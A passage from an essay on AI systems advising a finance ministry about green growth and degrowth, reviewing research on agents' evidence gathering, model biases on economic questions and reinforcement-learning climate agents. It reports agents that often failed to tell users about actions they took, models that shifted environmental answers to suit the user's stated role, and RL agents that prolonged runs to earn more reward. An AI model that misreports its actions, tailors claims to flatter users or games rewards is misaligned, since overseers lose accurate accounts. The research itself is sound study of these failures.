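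The evidence may also come too late. Suppose the ministry plans for ten equal years at a credence of 80% and can't undo push. Pushing from the start scores 760. Hedging for $n$ years and then acting on the facts scores

$$73n + 83.5\,(10-n)$$

which is higher only if the facts arrive within about seven years. If the evidence is right only 80% of the time, the limit falls to about five and a half. UNEP's figures on world emissions in 2030, due in late 2031, would just meet it. The figures for 2035 would not.

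New evidence may never settle some disputes. In the two-period example, hedging first is worthwhile only if the chance of learning the facts before the second period is above 40%. A chance that high seems plausible for emissions, but doubtful for the effect of extra income on life satisfaction in rich countries. Researchers with different politics may also interpret the same new study in opposite ways, and anyone who benefits from delay can always ask for another study. A system that recommends waiting can guard against this by stating beforehand which result would change its recommendation, when it expects that result, and what the ministry should do if it doesn't arrive.

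An AI system that acts at scale also changes the evidence it will later receive. If fifty finance ministries all hedge on the same system's advice, nobody will observe how uncapped growth would have turned out. If the system's grants favour clean technology, they may speed up decoupling, so its forecast of decoupling becomes partly a forecast of its own behaviour. A system that funds solar farms only in sunny regions with good grid connections will see nearly all of them succeed, and could wrongly conclude that solar farms do as well elsewhere.

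Deliberately varying policy across regions would help. Suppose a country has a hundred similar regions and the ministry's credence is 50%. If ten regions push while the others hedge, the average sacrifice is about 1.1 points per region in the first period, while knowing the speed of decoupling is worth 7.5 points in every later period. The comparison favors variation, but it assumes that ten regions can reveal how a whole economy would behave and that the ministry can reverse whatever happens in them. The people in those ten regions would also bear the risk for everyone else.

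### How language-model agents gather evidence

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for facts that matter. The researchers gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff, with incomplete records. A simulated official knew the missing facts but answered only specific questions. The researchers used a solver to work out which facts could change the best plan, and paired many of these with similar facts that could not. In one task, the best plan changes because the first of two vehicles has to be back by 10:00, but is unaffected by the second having to be back by 10:40.

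The agents' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of the tasks. That fell to 5% to 28% when the researchers supplied all the facts at the start, so most of the failures came from not finding out the facts. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't. Even when it asked about 11 questions per task on one set of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Real officials might volunteer more than the simulated one, but in sessions with 19 people, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it.

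An agent should also consider how likely a problem is when deciding whether to look for it. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested four models, since replaced by newer ones, in 900 scenarios. Each model could inspect safety evidence before launching a system, sometimes with a penalty, or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling scored 0.

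If a problem always made the launch fail, inspection would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10%, and 105 points when it was 70%. An inspection costing 30 or 60 points would therefore be worthwhile only at 70%. Yet raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by only 13 to 21 percentage points in three of the four models. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, inspected almost every time. Severity had a much larger effect, raising the inspection rate of OpenAI's o3 from 15% to 89%. The models nearly always justified their choices in terms of expected value, so their explanations gave little sign that they were neglecting probability. A budget system with the same habit would investigate a frightening climate scenario about as readily at 10% as at 70%.

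Agents also misjudge when to stop looking. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models often settle on an easy but inferior solution and make poor use of their remaining chances to investigate. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) links such behaviour to training that rewards only finishing the task. Agents can also gather more evidence than they need. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five models search for good candidates, including real proteins, using noisy measurements. Three spent most of their budget re-testing candidates they had already measured, while another relied on single readings. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents correctly judged how useful their evidence was but rarely acted on that judgement. When the researchers doubled the budget, some small models made 61% to 71% more queries and gained nothing.

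Zhang tested whether agents notice when reading a record would remove an option. The agents could read records and then travel back in time once to change an event, but whatever they had read stayed true. In one story, a troupe can dance only if a golden dragon head was on its van. An agent can go back and load the head, unless it has already seen a photo of the head left behind in the hall, so it does best not to look at the photo. Across 30 stories of this type, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the harmful record in 28% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Adding a note under every record that reading it could make some changes impossible cut these rates to 3%, 6% and 1%.

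Time travel is an artificial device, but a public inquiry can also remove options. If a ministry announces that it is studying a ban on logging, landowners may cut down their trees before it publishes its findings. That such a plain reminder worked suggests the three models could work out the consequences but didn't do so unprompted.

Some agents respond to reversibility, as the theory of option value recommends. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated several tests with an action that users could reverse. In one, four of 13 agents became more willing to act, by 21 to 44 percentage points. But in another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about it in at most half of those runs, and a minister won't know to reverse a grant if she isn't told there was a reason to question it.

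Software outside the model could do part of this reasoning. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents compare the expected gain from a question with the burden of answering it. This did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that agents explore more sensibly when they start with well-calibrated probabilities. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, software that enforced agents' own judgements about when to stop raised five models' average success by about 3 to 10 percentage points.

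The ministry would still have to supply the scores and weights, which are mostly given in these tests. With the scores in the worked example and equal weights, such software would direct the system to start with research on decoupling if its credence in fast decoupling was 50%, and with a citizens' assembly if it was 20%.

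## How current AI systems treat contested economic questions

If the ministry supplied no weights, its system would use whatever weights it had learned in training. Language models have leanings on both facts and values, although nobody wrote them down, and researchers have started to measure them. All five views depend to some extent on the results. Even a system that only informs ministers can slant a brief through its beliefs about cause and effect.

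### How much growth counts

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, measured value weights with a conjoint experiment, a survey method that varies several features of an option at once to estimate how much each affects the answer. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the finance minister of "Country X", whose staff economists had projected a stimulus package's effects over two years. The model scored the package from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt) without explaining itself. Combining five policies with seven effects that could each be high or low produced 640 vignettes, and Chupilkin ran each one 100 times.

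| Projected effect | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| More inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

These are value weights rather than beliefs because each vignette states the facts. The model doesn't have to judge whether a stimulus will raise emissions, only how much it matters if it does. Two models could give identical scores even if one thought decoupling was easy and the other thought it was impossible. The separation is imperfect because the projections stop after two years. A model might mark down high debt because it believes a crisis will come in year five.

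The weights also depend on how large a change each vignette describes. "Low" growth in the experiment is half a percentage point above the forecast and "high" growth is two points above, a difference of only 1.5 points. Inequality varies by four points on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 100. Each percentage point of growth changes the score by about 2 points, and each Gini point changes it by about 3.6, so most of the apparent five-to-one difference disappears. Environmental harm can't be converted this way, because the vignettes describe emissions and pollution only as rising or falling. If the weights held for larger changes, a policy that raised pollution would need more than seven extra percentage points of growth to score as well as one that cut it.

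A low weight on growth isn't necessarily a flaw. A system that valued only final ends would also give growth little weight once the outcomes for jobs, inequality and the environment were known, because growth would then mainly add income. But income still matters, especially in a poor country, and the vignettes don't specify how rich Country X is.

Chupilkin repeated the stimulus vignettes with four other models. The effect of high growth on the score ranged from −0.9 points (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) to +6.3 (GPT-4o). High unemployment lowered the score by 12 points in Claude Haiku 3.5 and by 42 in Claude Sonnet 3.5. All five models gave unemployment the most weight, but a ministry that switched suppliers would still have substantially changed how it weighted the effects. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old, so these numbers are a poor guide to any system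 a ministry would buy now.

### Beliefs about cause and effect

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested beliefs instead. They started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals on how a treatment affected an outcome. A model read a description of the setting and had to predict whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. For 1,056 of the findings, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers. For example, supporters of intervention might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while supporters of free markets might expect it to reduce hiring.

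The 20 models ranged from GPT-4o mini and small Llama models to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which have newer successors. Every model was less accurate on the contested items than on the rest. The closed-source models averaged 61% on the contested items and 75% on the rest, and the open-source models averaged 52% and 64%.

In 878 of the contested items, the published result matched one side's expectation. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 70.3% when the result matched the interventionist side's expectation and 59.8% when it matched the market side's. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate on interventionist-side results, by as much as 20 points in Qwen 3-8B. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were more accurate on market-side results, by 0.9, 3.3 and 0.4 points respectively.

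To check whether the gap arose because market-side items are harder, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of every item, then compared 352 items from each side with the same mix of topics and difficulty. The gap in the same 17 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. However, GPT-5-mini was also one of the models tested, and it had the published result when it rated each item. If it treated market-side results as unlikely, it may have overrated the difficulty of those items, and the matching would then have removed some of the slant it was meant to isolate.

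Much of the gap could also arise without any slant. Of the 878 results, 58% favor the interventionist side. A hypothetical neutral model might know the answer to 30% of the items and guess the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 58% of the time because that answer is correct that often. It would be right on about 70% of the interventionist items and 60% of the market ones, almost exactly the averages for the 20 models. Matching items for difficulty wouldn't remove this effect, because the model would still guess in the same proportions. Real models can also answer "no effect" or "mixed", so the calculation is only an illustration.

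The direction of the errors is better evidence than the accuracy gap. The neutral model would make about 150 mistakes in each direction. Mistakes towards the interventionist side outnumbered mistakes towards the market side by an average of 2.3 in every 100 errors among the closed-source models and 7.3 among the open-source models. The models therefore probably lean towards intervention, but less than the accuracy gap suggests.

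The labels have limits too. The labels for what each side would expect came from four language models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, and all four families were also under test. Two economics professors checked 126 of the labels. One accepted 94% and the other 98%, but agreeing with an existing label is easier than labelling from scratch. The "correct" answer is also one paper's finding in one setting, and journals may publish some kinds of result more readily than others.

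The main limitation for the growth dispute is that environmental economics is not among the seven fields that Lee and colleagues analysed separately. A model's slant in one field is a poor guide to its slant in another, since the gap was about 20 points in healthcare and 15 in welfare policy but only 1 in trade. They also asked models for a single answer rather than a probability, so the main results can't show whether a model's uncertainty is appropriate.

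### Environmental attitudes and the user's identity

*Greener Than Humans?*, from June 2026, compared 31 models with a 2024 survey of 2,552 German adults. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 10 on "affect" (feelings about the environment) and "cognition" (ways of thinking about it). On both scales, 19 models scored higher than the average German and only four scored lower. They found no systematic relationship between the scores and a model's size, release year or country of origin. But 22 of the models were within one standard deviation of the German average.

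One pair of questions came close to separating facts from values by asking what a tonne of CO2 costs society and what emitting it *should* cost. Most models gave a figure between €50 and €200, below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300. They tended to put the cost to society higher than the price they recommended. The researchers are wary of these answers because the same model's valuation of an ecosystem could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether they asked in billions or trillions.

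They also tested whether three of the models changed their answers to suit the user. Before the questions, they added a sentence presenting the user as a CFO ("I am the CFO of a large corporation"), a scientist, a campaigner or an economically liberal politician. In a separate condition, they told the model to play the role itself ("You are the CFO…"). The table gives the average distance each model moved from its usual position on the two scales.

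| Model | When the user states a role | When the model is given the role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.63 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 1.28 |

These shifts are large, given that the 31 models' usual scores all lie between about 6 and 10. A model told to play a CFO ought to answer differently, but a model has much less reason to change its answer because a CFO is asking. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted more when a CFO was asking than when it was told to play one. All three models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

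Whether such a shift is harmful depends on whether the system changed its factual claims or the standard it applied. If a minister says she used to run an environmental charity, the system could reasonably ask whether she wants the environment standard, but it should still give her the same emissions forecast as anyone else. The scores can't show which changed, because both scales mix facts with values. Even the "affect" scale includes the claim that climate change threatens livelihoods in Germany.

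If a system's forecast changes with the user, a finance minister and an environment minister could ask it about decoupling and each hear their own view confirmed. Both would then come to the cabinet meeting believing the evidence supported them. Developers who test even-handedness with paired prompts would detect this only if the pairs also varied who was asking.

### Agents trained in a simulated economy

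Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results, might seem to avoid these problems. An agent that learns in a simulated world has no political writing to imitate. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained small neural networks from scratch to manage a simplified world. The world has three quantities: excess carbon in the atmosphere ($A$), economic output ($Y$) and know-how about renewable energy ($S$). Know-how accumulates as people use renewables and slowly fades. Output and emissions ($E$) follow these equations:

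$$\frac{dY}{dt} = (\beta - \theta A)\,Y \qquad\qquad E = \frac{1}{1+(S/\sigma)^2}\cdot\frac{Y}{\varepsilon\,\phi}$$

The basic growth rate $\beta$ is 3% a year, and $\theta A$ is the growth lost to climate damage. The first fraction in the emissions equation is fossil fuels' share of energy, which falls to half when know-how reaches $\sigma$. The constant $\varepsilon$ converts output into energy, and $\phi$ converts energy into carbon.

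Each year the agent can halve the basic growth rate, speed up the energy transition by making renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, do both, or do neither. The run ends if excess carbon passes 345 billion tonnes or output falls below $40 trillion a year. The agents learned to use both measures at first and then mostly just the second. Strnad and colleagues concluded that a temporary slowing of growth might be necessary to stay within planetary boundaries, which someone looking for support for degrowth could easily quote.

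The reward determines what the agent tries to achieve. When Strnad and colleagues rewarded agents for their distance from the two limits, the agents always headed for a future with no excess carbon and endless growth. When they rewarded agents only for staying within the limits, some did the same, but others settled into a fossil-fuel economy just inside the limits, which they had to keep managing forever.

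In *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, 2022), some of the apparent support for degrowth came from the way the agents were rewarded. Some agents kept slowing growth long after they had escaped danger. Wolf thinks they were putting off the end of the run because each extra year earned more points. He then halved the reward in any year when an agent used one of the two policy measures, and cut it to a quarter when it used both. The two agents that still learned to reach the green future now stopped intervening once the danger had passed. The other two never intervened and failed.

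The agents' actions in the early years depended much less on the reward. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper, reported that under all three rewards tested, about three-quarters of the first 50 actions combined both measures and the rest used the energy transition alone. The agents had little choice under the equations, because they start close to the carbon limit with an economy that runs almost entirely on fossil fuels.

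Those equations also build in an answer to the dispute about decoupling. Once renewables supply nearly all the energy, know-how grows as fast as output. Fossil fuels' share then falls with the square of output, so doubling the economy halves its emissions. A sceptic about green growth would reject this assumption, and training cannot test it.

Suppose the equations were changed slightly so that fossil fuels' share could never fall below a fifth, because some industries had no alternative. Output would then keep growing until climate damage cancelled the growth, at 350 billion tonnes of excess carbon, which is above the limit of 345 billion. To stay within the limit, an agent would have to halve the growth rate at least some of the time, indefinitely. Degrowth would become a permanent measure instead of a temporary one, even though the reward and the learning method were the same.

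Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, made a change of this kind with two agents sharing one atmosphere. Both were rewarded for staying far from the limits. When climate change did only a quarter as much damage to one agent's economy, that agent behaved much like one rewarded for output alone. An observer who saw only its behavior might conclude that it had been given that reward, when the actual difference was how much climate change damaged its economy.

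Later work makes the value judgement easier to see. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) keeps temperature and world output as separate rewards and trains agents under 100 different weightings of the two, so policymakers can compare the results and choose between them. This is an improvement, but the factual assumptions are handled as before. The amount of carbon each region emits per unit of output, before any climate policy, still comes from a published scenario rather than from anything the agents learn.

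Agreement on facts and values would also not be enough if many systems acted separately. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) gave four identical agents the same costs and climate. When agreements were non-binding, each agent had a reason to let the others cut emissions, and together they did worse than if all had made an equal effort. A low penalty for breaking promises improved the results, but a high one led agents to avoid ambitious promises. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, not a forecast of what countries will do.

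### Letting a system act on its own credences

None of these studies measured the probability that models assign to fast decoupling, so they give a ministry no direct reason to trust a model's estimate on the question that matters most to it. Their findings are not reassuring, since value weights varied between suppliers and environmental attitudes varied with the user.

Even a small shift of this kind could change the policy. Under the environment standard in the worked example, a system would switch from "hedge" to "restrain" if its credence fell from 60% to 50% because of the user's job, without any new evidence.

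A ministry can supply its own weights for income and nature instead of relying on a model's, and it needs to do so anyway if parliament is to decide how the two compare. Replacing the model's beliefs is harder. The ministry could require the system to use a published forecast of emissions, but the system would still have to judge how each grant or tax affects the economy, and Lee and colleagues found errors in judgements of that kind. The ministry could handle doubtful credences as it would handle contested standards, letting the system act alone only where its recommendation would be the same for any credence in a wide range and sending other cases to an official. It could do this at least until someone has tested whether the system's credence follows the evidence.

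The simulated economies suggest a risk for systems that learn one set of facts too well. Wolf trained agents while randomly changing the equations' parameters at the start of each run. Small changes did little harm, but once some parameters could be half or one and a half times their usual values, the best agents averaged a reward of about 230, compared with 200 for choosing actions at random. The agents saw only the current levels of carbon, output and know-how, so they had little way to tell which parameter values applied. A system in a real ministry could at least read the evidence, though it might not act on it.

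### The missing test

None of these studies varied the evidence on decoupling to check whether a model's support for growth changed in proportion. Chupilkin varied the outcomes but presented them as settled forecasts. *Greener Than Humans?* varied the user but not the evidence. Lee and colleagues came closest when they showed models one published finding from a related area before asking a contested question. On average, this changed how often the models' answers favored the same side as the example by less than five percentage points, in no consistent direction. But the example concerned a different cause and effect, so a sensible reader might not have changed her answer much either.

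A proper test doesn't need to assume anything about the right values. Let $L$ be how much better a model rates push than restrain. The tester first asks for both ratings on the assumption that decoupling will certainly be fast, then on the assumption that it will certainly be slow. If the ratings measure expected value, the lead at any credence $p$ should lie on the straight line between those two answers:

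$$L(p) = p\,L_{\text{fast}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{slow}}$$

The tester then gives separate copies of the model different sets of invented studies about an invented country, so that they can't fall back on what they know of the real literature. Each copy states its credence in fast decoupling and rates the two policies. If each study is four times as likely to report the truth as the opposite, and the model starts at 50%, a model using the worked example's scores should answer as follows:

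| Studies shown | Credence in fast decoupling | Push's lead, income standard | Push's lead, environment standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two favouring slow | 6% | −1 | −65 |
| One favouring slow | 20% | 10 | −52 |
| None | 50% | 33 | −25 |
| One favouring fast | 80% | 55 | 2 |
| Two favouring fast | 94% | 66 | 15 |

A second study that points the same way as the first should have less effect, so support has to be proportional to credence, not to the number of studies.

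A model could fail the test in several ways, each requiring a different remedy. If its credence barely changed, it would be ignoring the evidence, and the ministry would need another source of forecasts. If its credence changed but its support for growth did not, it would be treating growth as valuable in itself or repeating a slogan. If its support changed more than its change in credence could explain, it might be reacting to the tone of the studies. Repeating the test with different users would show whether a minister's job title affected the answer as much as a study did.

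In Tafveez's experiments on inspecting for safety problems, most models responded only weakly when a problem became seven times as likely, which gives some reason to expect failures here too. The new test would be easy to run, since Chupilkin collected 64,000 answers for the main experiment alone. It should include grant decisions as well as ratings, in case a model states one credence and acts on another.
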